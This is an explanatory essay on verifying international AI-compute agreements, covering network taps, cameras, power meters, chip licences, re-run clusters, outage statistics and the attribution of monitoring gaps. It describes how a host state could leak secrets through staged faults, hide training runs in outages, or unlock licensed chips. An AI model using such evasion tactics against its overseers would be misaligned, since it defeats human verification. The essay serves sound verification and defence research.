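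Equipment failures can also be used to leak information. A deliberately wrong result from an inspector's device can leak one bit, because it stops a report from going out. The host can leak information by cutting off an answer at a chosen token and blaming the hardware. Using failure rates from one of Meta's training runs, the gateway's designers estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, which the host could use to send out roughly 1,000 bits. That is far too little to steal a model, but both sides would still want to limit how many faults they tolerate. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults in the inspector's equipment.

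He has not decided where the inspector's end of the line should be. He raises the possibility of stationing a representative of the inspector near or inside the host's facility. The representative could collect hashes without a long cable, but would need the host's permission to be there.

### Cameras, seals and alarms

The gateway is useful only if no other cable leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the site to ensure this, but their paper does not cover that monitoring. Cankaya's draft calls for continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters or leaves, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would check seals and other components at random.

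In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues class cameras as a supplementary measure, one of several they consider too limited in scope or too easy to get around. They envisage tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as IAEA inspectors do with some of the agency's cameras. Most data centers already have security cameras, but those belong to the operator.

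The inspector would own its cameras and seals, and the host would probably power the cameras. Cameras that inspectors check on site need no data cable, but their recordings stay in the building until the next visit. A passive seal is the least dependent device because it needs neither electricity nor a cable. While it stays in place, it will show whether somebody has opened a cabinet, but inspectors cannot look at it if the host keeps them out.

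Cankaya also wants the inspector to install sensors that detect unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers. To protect the host's secrets, these would send the inspector nothing except an alarm when they detected a violation. The inspector therefore couldn't tell a sensor that the host had unplugged from one with nothing to report. A heartbeat, a regular signal that the sensor is still working, would fix this, but the host would then have another signal to check for hidden messages.

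### Power meters

Baker and colleagues suggest placing electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers. Inspectors could use the meters to work out how long the chips were active and compare this with the work the host declared, without reading any of the data center's data.

Suppose the meters show 10,000 chips running for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. The host declares a training run, and other checks confirm that the run took place. The inspector then estimates the chip-hours it needed:

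chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that useful work achieves. If the estimate is 6.48 million chip-hours, 10 percent of the total is unexplained, which is as much as 1,000 chips could do in the same month. The host may have hidden a second job, or its engineers may have run the first one inefficiently. Utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work and the hardware, so a careless estimate could lead inspectors to miss a large violation or accuse an honest host.

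The inspector could own the meters, but they would sit on the host's electrical equipment and measure electricity that the host supplies. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors read them on site under the owner's supervision, because sending the readings out could create a security risk. The meters would therefore not need a data link, but inspectors would have to visit to get the readings. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and backup generators that bypass the meters.

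If the host bars the inspector from the data center, the inspector still has the readings from earlier visits. The meters may continue counting for months, but nobody outside will know the total, and the host will have plenty of time to tamper with the meters.

### Security features inside the chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could support verification. One, secure boot, is meant to let a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate stating which model and data it used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other.

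Unlike in the usual arrangement, the host owns the hardware in this layer, and the inspector might control an important key. The chip's maker normally decides which software to approve, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to the inspector. The host would still supply the chips' power and the network that carries the certificates out.

A host could run a forbidden job and delete the certificate. One defense is to make each chip keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, so that a missing one leaves a gap. Another is to keep the certificates in ordinary memory and ensure that the chip never loses power. With the second method, the record would depend on the host's electricity, since a single power cut would erase it.

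More fundamentally, inspectors may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Inspectors would need to check the chips for hidden flaws, and a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

If the host stops cooperating, the inspector keeps the certificates it has already received. The chips continue to work for the host unless their makers built them to stop without regular authorization.

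### The cluster that re-runs sampled work

In Cankaya's design, a small group of computers inside the host's facility would repeat some of the work behind the hashes to check whether it was allowed, because a hash alone cannot show that.

The inspector picks a hash at random and sends it in through a one-way link. The host supplies the original data, along with details such as which model and software it used. At least three separate sets of computers then receive the same data, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set confirms that the data match the hash, repeats the computation and checks the result against the rules. If all the sets agree, the host's transceivers send out a short verdict. When there is no violation, the verdict might contain only the hash the inspector picked.

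The inspector would program the equipment, which might fill only three racks but would handle the host's models and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. He therefore puts the equipment inside the host's building, so that confidential data never leaves, even encrypted. He also considers using fewer, shared sites, which would be easier to guard but would require the host to send its secrets out. He lists how to power the equipment securely as another open question.

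This layer needs the host's active help more often than any other. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a host that falsifies one record in a thousand, the inspector needs about 3,000 random checks, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95, and the host has to find and hand over the right data for each one. Cankaya treats missing data as an outright failure by the host, so a host that wanted to seem compliant would gain nothing by occasionally refusing. A host that stopped answering altogether would fail every check, but the inspector would learn nothing about the work behind the hashes.

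The host's own computers could also hold up a verdict. Under Cankaya's rules, nothing leaves the cluster if the three sets disagree, and the disagreement triggers an investigation. This protects the host from a false report by the inspector's machine, but it also lets a faulty or rigged machine on the host's side block a true one.

Cankaya's backup plan would replace the cluster with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a host prove mathematically that it had done a computation as claimed without revealing the data. He cites a test in which a single graphics chip took 803 seconds to produce such a proof for one pass of 2,048 tokens through a modest-sized model. If the method becomes fast enough, the inspector will no longer need its own machines to handle the host's secrets. The host could still end the checks, though, by refusing to produce the proofs.

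Once the host withdraws, the cluster is idle and the inspector is left with earlier verdicts and unexamined hashes. If cooperation resumes and the host has kept the data, the inspector can test those hashes.

### Human inspectors

Inspectors work for the inspecting body and can remember what they have seen even if the host cuts the power. They don't need a data cable from the host, but they do need its permission to enter.

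Much of the equipment depends on inspectors' visits, because somebody has to confirm that the taps are on the right cables, look at the seals, read the meters and take optical parts to a laboratory for testing. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check a building's design during construction, so that it has no hidden rooms for extra computers. Cankaya expects hosts to worry that inspectors might carry secrets out, and suggests that a host could insist on teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another.

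Inspectors can also learn from the host's employees. Large AI projects involve many people, and published contributor lists range from 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues would require the host to send relevant staff regularly to an office secured by the inspector. If everybody goes, the host cannot easily tell who has reported a violation.

If the host ends these visits, the inspector keeps what employees have already said. Individuals may still come forward, but at greater risk, because anyone who contacts the inspector will stand out.

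### Six layers under one host

Baker and colleagues claim that states could eventually verify an AI agreement through six "largely independent" layers, each a set of methods that could, if fully developed, verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers are chip security features, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work.

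The claim is mostly persuasive for covert circumvention, the concern it addresses. A host that finds a flaw in a chip's security still has to explain the electricity it used. If it also falsifies the power readings, an engineer who helped may reveal it. The layers can protect one another, because tampering with a device usually requires people who might expose it. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5 percent of the time.

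The taps and the analog sensors are less independent than they look. Data from both must be compared with the host's declared work, a task Baker and colleagues generally assign to small clusters that both sides have secured. A host that secretly gained control of such a cluster could undermine both layers. The two also rely on much the same enclosures, cameras and inspections to prevent tampering.

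A host willing to block monitoring openly can disable several layers at once by withdrawing something they all need, without having to deceive each layer separately.

| Layer in Baker and colleagues' scheme | Needs the host's electricity | Needs access to the host's building | Needs the host's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network taps | Yes, unless someone solves the power problem | Yes | Yes |
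| Analog sensors | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | No | No, if staff visit an outside office | Yes for regular visits, no for someone who comes forward alone |
| Interviews with staff | No | No, if they take place elsewhere | Yes |
| National intelligence | No | No | No |

The host could stop all three technical layers with one order to shut down the monitoring. It could also end the interviews and most of the whistleblower program by forbidding its staff to meet inspectors. National intelligence would continue because it doesn't depend on the host's permission. Satellite images, which Baker and colleagues treat as a supplement, would also continue.

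The monitoring that the host could not disable is therefore mostly what states could do without an agreement. Intelligence agencies might learn of a forbidden training run from an intercepted message or a human source. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective this intelligence gathering would be, and that third parties would find its evidence harder to verify. States with weak agencies would have to rely on those with stronger ones. A government that knew of a violation might also be unable to convince others without exposing its source.

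In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume that a host that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. This would give the inspector something definite to report, but it would not reveal what the chips were doing. The report's effect would also depend on how other states responded, and the study does not cover enforcement. In North Korea's case, sanctions came only after a nuclear test.

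### When several layers stop at once

Even without a hostile host, shared dependencies make a complete loss of monitoring much more likely than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a data center has taps, cameras and power meters, and each of these is out of action on 1 percent of days. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are out on the same day is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

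or one day in a million. The inspector could expect to lose everything about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each layer's outages come from events that stop all three, such as a power failure in the hall. Let q be the chance that one layer is out and β the share of its outages with a common cause. The chance that all three are out is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

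which is about one day in a thousand, or once every 2.7 years. Almost all of this comes from the first term, the common-cause failures. The three layers still break down separately as rarely as before, but that hardly matters any more.

Adding a fourth layer on the same power supply would barely help. If all failures were independent, it would reduce the chance of a total outage to one day in 100 million. With the shared cause, the chance stays at about one day in a thousand, because the same power failure stops the fourth layer too. The inspector would gain more by moving one layer to a different power supply. The 10 percent here is an invented figure. No measured one exists yet, because nobody has operated such a system in a data center under an international agreement.

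All of these numbers are for accidental outages that happen at a steady rate. A host that decides to end the monitoring can switch off the taps, cameras and meters together, on any day it chooses. Once it has given the order, the chance that all three are out is close to 100 percent, whether or not their accidental failures are independent.

Better equipment could reduce each layer's outages from 1 percent of days to 0.1 percent, and separate power supplies could bring β close to zero. The inspector would then have far fewer accidental gaps in monitoring, but if all the equipment was in one building and depended on the host's permission, the host could shut it down as easily as before.

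## What a monitoring gap costs and how to read one

After a monitoring gap, how much an inspector can learn about what happened depends mostly on what the activity left behind. Uranium in a drum can still be weighed, but a computation that finished during the gap may have left only a file.

### Material, machines and computation

Declared nuclear material is the easiest to account for after a gap, because inspectors can measure it again, as they did at Chornobyl in April 2022. Remeasuring takes time and requires access, but it shows how much material is missing, if any, and nobody has to reconstruct the unmonitored weeks.

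Past centrifuge production is harder to establish, because the finished parts could be anywhere in the country. In June 2022, the IAEA thought it could bridge a gap in Iran of three to four weeks at most. It warned that a longer gap would require "significantly more stringent safeguards measures" before it could confirm Iran's declarations. Even so, centrifuges are physical objects that must be installed in a hall with electricity and uranium to be useful, and inspectors may one day find them there.

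Computation leaves much less evidence to find. The chips look the same after a forbidden training run as before it, and the electricity has turned into heat. The product is a file of the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and Baker and colleagues price a solid-state drive of that size at $90. They consider AI computing relatively easy to monitor because it needs specialized chips in large buildings, but this helps an inspector only if the monitoring happens while the chips are running.

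The host could later use the file on hardware that nobody monitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI, the institute where Cankaya works. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the same trillion-weight model if the host compressed each weight to one byte. That is too little hardware to serve millions of customers, but a government might need to serve only a few users.

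### What the host could still show

Under Cankaya's design, how much an inspector can learn from a data center's logs after a monitoring gap depends on whether the network taps kept running. If the taps ran and only the connection to the inspector failed, the hashes arrive late, but the inspector can still use them to check the logs. If the taps stopped, there are no hashes for that period, and the host can later write whatever log it likes.

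The host may also have deleted its data for a legitimate reason, such as privacy. Expense would not justify deletion, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' data would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it. But the data may include medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies already offer to retain nothing. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a storage period of perhaps days, especially where checks have found no discrepancies. With a seven-day limit and a 28-day gap, the first three weeks of records would be gone before the inspector returned. An agreement could require the host to stop deleting data whenever monitoring fails, but the inspector could not enforce this during the gap.

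Saved models are another possible source. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for checking training runs, would have developers keep a "training transcript" until an inspector had examined it. The transcript includes the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). Each checkpoint may take up terabytes, and pausing to save it slows the training. An inspector could repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. This would confirm a run that the host had declared, but a host that had secretly trained a second model would not hand over its checkpoints.

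Re-running a sample of the logged work has a similar limit. It can show that a given model produces a given answer to a given question, but not when or where the computation happened. Without hashes to date the work, a host could fill the gap in its log with real work from another month or another building, and the inspector would have to search for duplicates to catch this.

The inspector needs complete records as well as genuine ones, because she is trying to establish that something did not happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had trained no model above a limit. The developer would have to verify all the work in its data centers and show that the total matched their full capacity. One unverified day would invalidate that proof, however good the records were for the rest of the year.

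The total is uncertain even without a gap because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Unless the inspector can confirm the repetition, the difference is large enough to hide a run that stricter limits would forbid.

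Engineers may remember what ran during the gap, and inconsistencies between their accounts could expose a false log. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well interviews would work, because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China interview researchers, but the researchers' home state may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. An engineer is unlikely to describe a secret training run in front of an official from her own government. The draft also bans retaliation against whistleblowers and offers them asylum, which would help someone already willing to take the risk.

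An inspector who learns nothing about the gap could still make whatever the host produced during it harder to use. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data and then testing samples to confirm that nothing else is stored there. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. If the host later reloaded a hidden model from outside, the file would have to pass the taps. The method is still at an early stage, and the host would have to take its machines out of service for the test. The method also wouldn't address a copy on a drive in somebody's desk or the 16 unmonitored chips.

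### How much computing fits in a gap

The inspector can still calculate the most computing that the host could have done:

operations in a gap = number of chips × useful operations per second × duration

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the site can perform

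100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

operations a day.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which gives the developer extra duties but does not ban the model. The much stricter draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any run above 10²² beforehand. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses.

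| Length of gap at the example site | Possible operations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10²² | The draft treaty requires approval above this |
| 42 minutes | 10²³ | The draft's limit for further training of an existing model |
| 7 hours | 10²⁴ | The draft bans new training runs above this |
| 21 hours | 3 × 10²⁴ | Training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025 |
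| 2.9 days | 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption |
| 28 days | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | The longest gap the IAEA thought it could bridge in Iran |

These times assume that every chip works on a single run, that the data and software are ready when the gap begins, and that nothing breaks down. The site would also have to stop serving its customers, who would notice. A host could avoid this by using a tenth of the chips, but it would then need 29 days to reach 10²⁵.

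The gap is more dangerous under other assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which they process faster, and reach half their peak speed. The example site would then pass 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and 10²⁵ in 28 hours. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ achieve now. The draft treaty restricts research into better training methods partly for this reason.

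Even brief outages add up at this speed. Monitors that work 99 percent of the time leave 3.65 unmonitored days a year, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. At 99.9 percent, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is still above the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴. To keep a year's unmonitored operations below that threshold, the monitors at this site would have to work about 99.92 percent of the time. A site with a million chips would need 99.992 percent.

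Adding the gaps together assumes that the host can use all of them. That is possible in principle, because a training run can stop at a checkpoint and resume days later. But unpredictable faults lasting a few minutes would be nearly useless to the host. It could realistically exploit the yearly total mainly when it can choose when the monitors fail, or when a few long outages account for most of that total.

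The same calculation shows how often the inspector's devices would need to report. The hourly heartbeat described earlier could leave a stoppage unnoticed for 64 minutes. If the host had stopped the taps as well as the line, the site could perform 1.5 × 10²³ operations in that time, more than the draft allows for further training of an existing model. For the inspector to notice before the site passed 10²² operations, the heartbeat interval and delay would have to total no more than about four minutes.

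### Fault, accident or choice

The formula gives a ceiling, which is the same for an honest host whose monitors failed for three days as for a cheating one. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling them apart the attribution problem. A failed check might come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip, or software that misclassified an unusual case.

Cosmic-ray errors are the easiest of these to deal with. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors. One puts the rate at up to 1 error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at up to 30. Even if the higher rate applied to every chip, a site with 100,000 of them would have about one such error every two weeks. The error would rarely fall in a record that the inspector had sampled, and repeating the calculation would usually settle the matter.

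An inspector cannot repeat an outage to find its cause. When the IAEA lost data from Ukraine in 2022, the apparent causes ranged from the shutdown of a town's mobile networks to a suspected fault in the agency's own equipment. Vienna would have seen the same loss of data if a host had disconnected the line on purpose.

The inspector can still estimate how likely cheating is, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Let p be the chance that the host was cheating, as she judged it before the outage. Let a be the chance of an outage if it was cheating and b the chance if it was not. After an outage, the chance that the host was cheating is

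p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the host cheats in 1 percent of cases (p), and outages occur in 90 percent of cheating cases (a) and 1 percent of honest cases (b). Out of 10,000 cases, the host cheats in 100, and 90 of those have outages. Of the 9,900 honest cases, 99 have outages too. The inspector therefore sees 189 outages, of which 90, or about 48 percent, involve cheating.

Now suppose the taps, cameras and power meters all failed together, although they ran on separate supplies. An innocent explanation is then less likely, so b might be only 0.1 percent. About ten honest cases would produce such an outage, and the chance of cheating rises to about 90 percent. This estimate depends on the systems really being separate, so the inspector should check the wiring before accusing anyone.

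Neither result proves that the host cheated. The inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how likely the inspector thought cheating was before the outage. Two rival states could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about what the outage meant. With b at 1 percent, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 0.1 percent would raise it to 8 percent after the outage, while one that had started at 10 percent would raise it to 91 percent.

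A patient host could also make the evidence uninformative by preparing a forbidden run and waiting for a genuine fault rather than causing an outage. Outages would then be equally common whether the host was cheating or honest, so the inspector's estimate would stay at 1 percent.

Repeated outages may be weaker evidence of cheating than they seem. If outages were independent, a second would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 48 percent to 99 percent. The same calculation would put the chance above 99.9 percent at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant, whose data link failed three times in 2022. But the plant was under military occupation each time, so the failures were hardly independent.

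Even if inspectors were certain that the host caused the outage, they would still not know what it did during the gap. The host might have wanted to hide a military project that the agreement allowed, or to gain leverage in a negotiation.

### Responding to an ambiguous outage

Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, in order of severity. The mildest is to ask the host for an explanation. Baker and colleagues cite arms control studies that favored a permanent expert commission for such questions. An honest host could show the commission the failed part and the maintenance record, and many outages would probably need no further response.

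If doubts remained, the inspector could investigate the suspect site more closely by checking more of its records, interviewing more of its staff or assigning more analysts and satellites to it. The expense would also give the host a reason to keep the equipment working. More sampling would help check the periods before and after the gap, but it cannot test hours for which the inspector has no hashes.

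The next step would reveal more of the host's secrets than the agreement normally allows. The automated checks could report more detail, or people could read the host's declarations directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the host's own employees, who may already have access, and might eventually let the inspector read the host's code. All this needs the host's cooperation, and an innocent host might well refuse to show its code to a rival. A refusal would therefore be ambiguous too, although an agreement could treat it as a violation.

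In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the host turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. This is the only response on the list that directly stops the amount of possible unmonitored computing from growing by 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It would be very expensive for an honest host whose monitoring failed because of a blown fuse, and it cannot undo a run that has already finished.

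Finally, other states could impose part of the penalty for each doubtful incident, or the full penalty with some probability, so that a host could not build up a large violation from many such incidents. Suppose the full penalty is 50 units and a cheat gains 10 from each gap. A penalty scaled to the 48 percent estimate would be 24 units, which is more than the cheat gains. But 99 of the 189 hosts penalized in the example would be innocent. States might not join an agreement that penalized them for equipment failures, particularly if the equipment belonged to the inspector.

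Baker and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence must be for each step, or how quickly one should follow another. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows ten days for clarification, and Scher and colleagues think that even five may be too long.

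They are right to worry, because if the monitors stayed off and the chips kept running, the example site could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in those five days, about 17 times the draft's limit for a training run. The complaining state could then request a "challenge inspection" of the site. If the treaty's governing council called for one, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, though they might miss a small drive. The extra day would bring the total to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, not counting those performed while the council was deciding.

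Another article of the draft could limit the damage. If the treaty's technical body finds that it cannot adequately verify what the chips are doing, the host must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. However, the article sets no deadline for that finding, and any member of the council can veto the technical body's decisions. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block a shutdown order against its own data centers or a challenge inspection, which needs consensus.

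If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the host give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also lets states take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes, when they have "credible evidence" of forbidden development. The draft defines 20 terms but not "credible evidence", so one government might think a 48 percent chance qualifies while another might not. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

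He wants both sides to agree in advance on an investigation that would require increasing disclosure until it reached a verdict of error or malice, but he leaves its content open as a partly political question. He also asks his readers what could be learned about it from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections, and how much hidden computing would matter.

Inspectors may be unable to reliably tell a staged power failure from a real one, even after further questions, because both can leave the same blown fuse and the same empty record. The parties would then need a rule for unexplained outages, such as a limit on how much unmonitored time, measured in operations, a site may accumulate before it has to shut down. Cankaya's proposed limit on faults comes closest to such a rule, but he gives no figure and intends it for faults that could leak the host's secrets.

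## Ways to reduce the host's leverage, and their costs

The host controls the building, so no design can stop it from ending the monitoring. But designers can make short failures harmless, save the record up to the moment of a shutdown, or make the chips stop working when the monitoring stops. Negotiators can arrange for the host to lose more if it ends the monitoring. All of these measures require the host to spend money or give up secrecy or control, and it has to agree to that before anyone installs the equipment.

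### Batteries, storage and a second link

Monitoring equipment should be able to run on its own for longer than a repair takes. The equipment at Chornobyl went about 58 days without a data link in 2022, so a device with room for only 30 days of records would have lost about four weeks of data. Storing records for that long would be cheap at an AI data center, because a hash is only 32 bytes. A network tap that made 10,000 hashes a second would produce about 28 gigabytes a day and take 72 days to fill a 2-terabyte drive.

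Batteries matter less in a data center than in a uranium store, because chips cannot compute without electricity, while someone can still remove uranium during a power failure. If the taps share a circuit with the chips, including any backup generator, a power failure that stops the taps will also stop the chips. The inspector would then need batteries mainly for the cameras, since someone could remove chips during a blackout, and for faults that affect only the taps. Sharing a circuit would not prevent the host from cutting the cable to a tap.

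A second data link helps only if it can keep working when the first fails. Energoatom said that every mobile network in the town beside the Zaporizhzhya plant shut down in May 2022. If so, a contract with a second mobile operator would not have helped, but a satellite link might have kept working. Two cables in the same trench have the same weakness, because an excavator can cut both at once.

The host objects that every extra link is another way for secrets to leave the building. The inspector could answer by limiting the second link to heartbeats. One 32-byte message every four minutes comes to about 11.5 kilobytes a day. Even if the device filled every message with stolen data, it would take about 475,000 years to send a 2-terabyte model. But a single message could leak a password, so the host would still want to check the messages.

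Equipment that keeps working through an outage preserves evidence, but it doesn't give the inspector timely warning. If the main link fails for 28 days, the stored hashes may eventually help expose a forbidden training run, but by then the host may have copied the finished model many times. A host that orders the equipment out will also disconnect both links and remove the batteries.

### Commitments that leave the country at once

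Iran could withhold the IAEA's recordings after 2021 because the only copies were in Iran. An AI host is unlikely to let its data leave the country, but it might let inspectors send out hashes of the data. The host could block future hashes, but it could not take back those already sent or alter the matching records without detection.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a version of this in 2023. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software built into the chips would periodically save a snapshot of a model's weights during training and calculate its hash. The chips would then store the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. Sending it is safer, because a hash that stays in the building is in the host's custody, as the recordings in Iran were.

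The interval between hashes determines how much the host could still falsify if it had stolen the device's signing key. The 100,000-chip site from the earlier example performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. With one hash an hour, the host could at any moment rewrite the record of up to 1.4 × 10²³ operations, more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for further training of an existing model. With one a minute, the limit falls to 2.4 × 10²¹, which is below every threshold in the draft. Any random delay the host adds to prevent hidden messages would lengthen the interval, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum.

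Hashes stored abroad cannot restore data destroyed in an incident like the one at Karaj. The inspector could also ask for encrypted copies, but a host could reasonably fear that somebody would one day break the encryption. A more acceptable option is to count missing data as the host's failure, as Cankaya does. An honest host would then have a reason to keep a backup in a second building of its own.

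Sending the hashes abroad can also protect the host. If a neutral state receives the same hashes, the inspector cannot replace one and then accuse the host of altering its log. After a shutdown, the last hash shows when the gap began, and a host that has kept its data can still prove what it did before then.

### Chips that stop when the monitoring stops

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when its safeguard fails, like an elevator whose brakes grip when the power goes out. A camera cannot do this for uranium, which remains available whether or not the camera is running. AI chips could be fail-closed if they needed regular permission to run. Most proposals use an expiring licence, a signed message that lets a chip compute for a limited time.

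Suppose each licence lasts six hours and the inspector renews it every hour. At 09:00, a chip generates a random number and sends it to the inspector. The inspector's computer requests a new heartbeat from every tap, camera and meter. If it receives them all, it signs a licence that contains the chip's random number. The chip checks the signature against a public key that its manufacturer built permanently into the circuits, and resets its countdown to six hours. Because the chip generates a new random number each time, the host cannot save old licences and reuse them.

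At 09:01, the host disconnects the taps. The check at 10:00 fails, so the inspector does not sign a new licence. The chips keep running on the 09:00 licence until 15:00, then stop. They can therefore run unmonitored for at most the time left on the licence when the monitoring fails, which here is five hours and 59 minutes. If the failure is an accident and technicians repair it by early afternoon, the chips never stop.

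The gap formula from the previous section gives the longest licence that keeps such a run below the draft treaty's ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds ≈ 6.9 hours

The inspector would have to renew the licence about every seven hours, or more often to leave time for repairs. A site with a million chips would need a new licence every 42 minutes.

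A limit in hours requires the inspector to know how fast the chips work, which depends on the number format they use. A licence could instead grant each chip an allowance of 10¹⁹ operations, which the chip would count down as it worked. Unexplained use would add up over successive licences, so the inspector would have to deduct it from the next allowance.

Ansari reviews a design by Petrie that works this way. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block checks the licence independently and has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Another scheme, from the US research organization RAND, would slow a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. This would disrupt an honest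 host less, but the example site could still reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days at that speed.

Fail-closed chips make accidents much more expensive. The Zaporizhzhya plant's data link failed for about six days in the summer of 2022. In a similar outage, a data center whose chips needed a new licence every six hours would be idle for nearly the whole time. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each and stay useful for four years, an idle day wastes about $2 million of hardware, before counting lost customers. An inspector living near the site could reduce this cost by checking the equipment in person and delivering licences by hand.

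#### Could the host unlock the chips?

The host has the chips in its own building, so its engineers can work on them indefinitely once it has expelled the inspectors. They do not need to unlock all 100,000 chips, since 1,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations within a month. A flaw in the licensing software might let them unlock every chip at once, and a stolen signing key would let the host write its own licences.

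Designers have proposed tamper-detecting enclosures that would permanently disable a chip by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in IAEA verification, because complete resistance to tampering is unrealistic. But such evidence is of little use once the host has expelled the inspectors who would look for it. An expiring licence can still delay such a host, but nobody has measured for how long.

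#### Could the inspector switch off the host?

A host has reason to fear these licences even if it never cheats. A rival could refuse to renew a licence, perhaps during a trade dispute or just before a war, and hospitals and ministries that relied on the data center would lose access to it too. A mistake or a hacked signing computer could do the same damage. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, because many states will not accept another party holding that much leverage over them.

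In their notes, Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Neither country could use its switch without risking retaliation. But a kill signal has to reach the chips, so a host can block it by unplugging a cable. This does not help a host whose chips need regularly renewed licences, because unplugging the cable also blocks the renewals.

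The draft treaty lists remote deactivation as one possible method for use when compliance cannot be verified. Its governing council would control deactivation, but the United States and China could each veto the deactivation of their own chips. A licence reverses the default, because the chips stop unless somebody agrees to let them continue.

Several governments could share the power to renew the chips' licences. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring multiple parties to approve any enforcement action, and Petrie and others propose licences that need approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments. The voting rule determines who can stop the chips. If the signatories are the host, its rival and three other states, and all five must sign, the rival can stop the chips alone. If three signatures are enough, the rival needs two allies to stop them, and the host needs two to keep them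 running.

A majority rule is also more reliable. If each government independently fails to respond to 1 percent of requests, a licence that needs all five signatures will fail about 5 percent of the time, while one that needs any three will fail about once in 100,000 attempts. The host would still worry about how the other three states would vote in a crisis. Ansari lists as open questions how to choose the signatories, manage their keys and handle a signatory that doesn't answer.

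#### How mature is the hardware?

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale. Off-switches and licences enforced by the chip still required research and development, defined as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Multi-party control of training runs was in the lowest category, "speculative".

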